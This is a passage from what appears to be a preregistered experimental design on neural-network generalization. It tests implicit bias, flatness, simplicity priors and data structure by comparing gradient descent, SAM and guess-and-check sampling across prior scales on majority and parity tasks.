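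This makes 2 × 4 × 6 = 48 combinations. Each uses the same 200 training sets and 50 networks per training set. Each training set has 16 inputs, and the other 112 are for testing. All the gradient methods start from copies of the same weights and stop when they first fit the training set.

Large starting weights can make gradient descent stall, so the researchers would scale each network's final layer to give all the networks the same average score size at the start. This scaling does not change the predicted labels. They would scale the scores again before measuring sharpness, with a measure that also accounts for the size of each weight.

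Guess and check is practical because the same collection of random networks can be used for every training set. If random networks matched a training set's labels as often as coin flips would, ten billion networks would yield about 150,000 matches. If the labels were a thousand times harder to match, there would still be about 150. Computing all 128 outputs for ten billion networks takes about 4 × 10¹⁶ operations, or roughly an hour at ten trillion operations per second. If fewer than 50 networks fit a training set, the researchers would exclude that set for every method and report the exclusion.

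The experimenters would decide beforehand to ignore differences in test error below three percentage points. If a difference typically varies by 10 points between training sets, averaging over 200 training sets leaves an uncertainty of about 0.7 points.

| Candidate | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias | Under majority, gradient descent has lower error than guess and check at the same σ | No such advantage at any σ |
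| Flatness | SAM lowers error more than random steps do, and more at the larger radius | SAM makes solutions flatter without lowering error more than random steps |
| Simplicity prior | Under majority, guess and check gets worse as σ rises | Its error stays the same, or is no better than chance even at σ = 1 |
| Data structure, here the link between single inputs and the label | Every method that generalizes under majority does worse under parity | A method generalizes equally well under both |

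σ affects gradient descent both through the prior and through how training proceeds. Guess and check depends only on the prior, so comparing the two methods helps separate these effects. If changing σ affects gradient descent much more than guess and check, the extra effect comes from how training proceeds.

Testing each method at each σ would show whether one cause can make up for the absence of another. If gradient descent does well at σ = 8, and guess and check does well at σ = 1 but fails at σ = 8, then either gradient descent or a strong prior is enough on its own. Researchers could then compare how often the two methods find each of the most common functions at σ = 1. A clear difference would show that gradient descent adds a bias of its own even where the two methods have the same error.

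Flatness could also be an intermediate cause, with gradient descent generalizing better than guess and check because it finds flatter solutions. If gradient descent generalizes better but its solutions are no flatter, flatness cannot explain its advantage. If its solutions are flatter, flatness might still be a by-product, so the comparison with SAM becomes important.

A straight boundary can separate the two classes under majority but not under parity, so the experiment could not show whether this or the label's link to single inputs caused a difference in results.

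Repeating the experiment on images would take much more computing time. Pakman and colleagues' longest run took 645 hours, so testing four priors on two datasets would take more than 5,000 hours if each run took that long and they ran one after another. Their networks also have ±1 weights, with no σ to vary, so experimenters would have to change the prior in another way, perhaps with activation functions like those Teney and colleagues learned from data.
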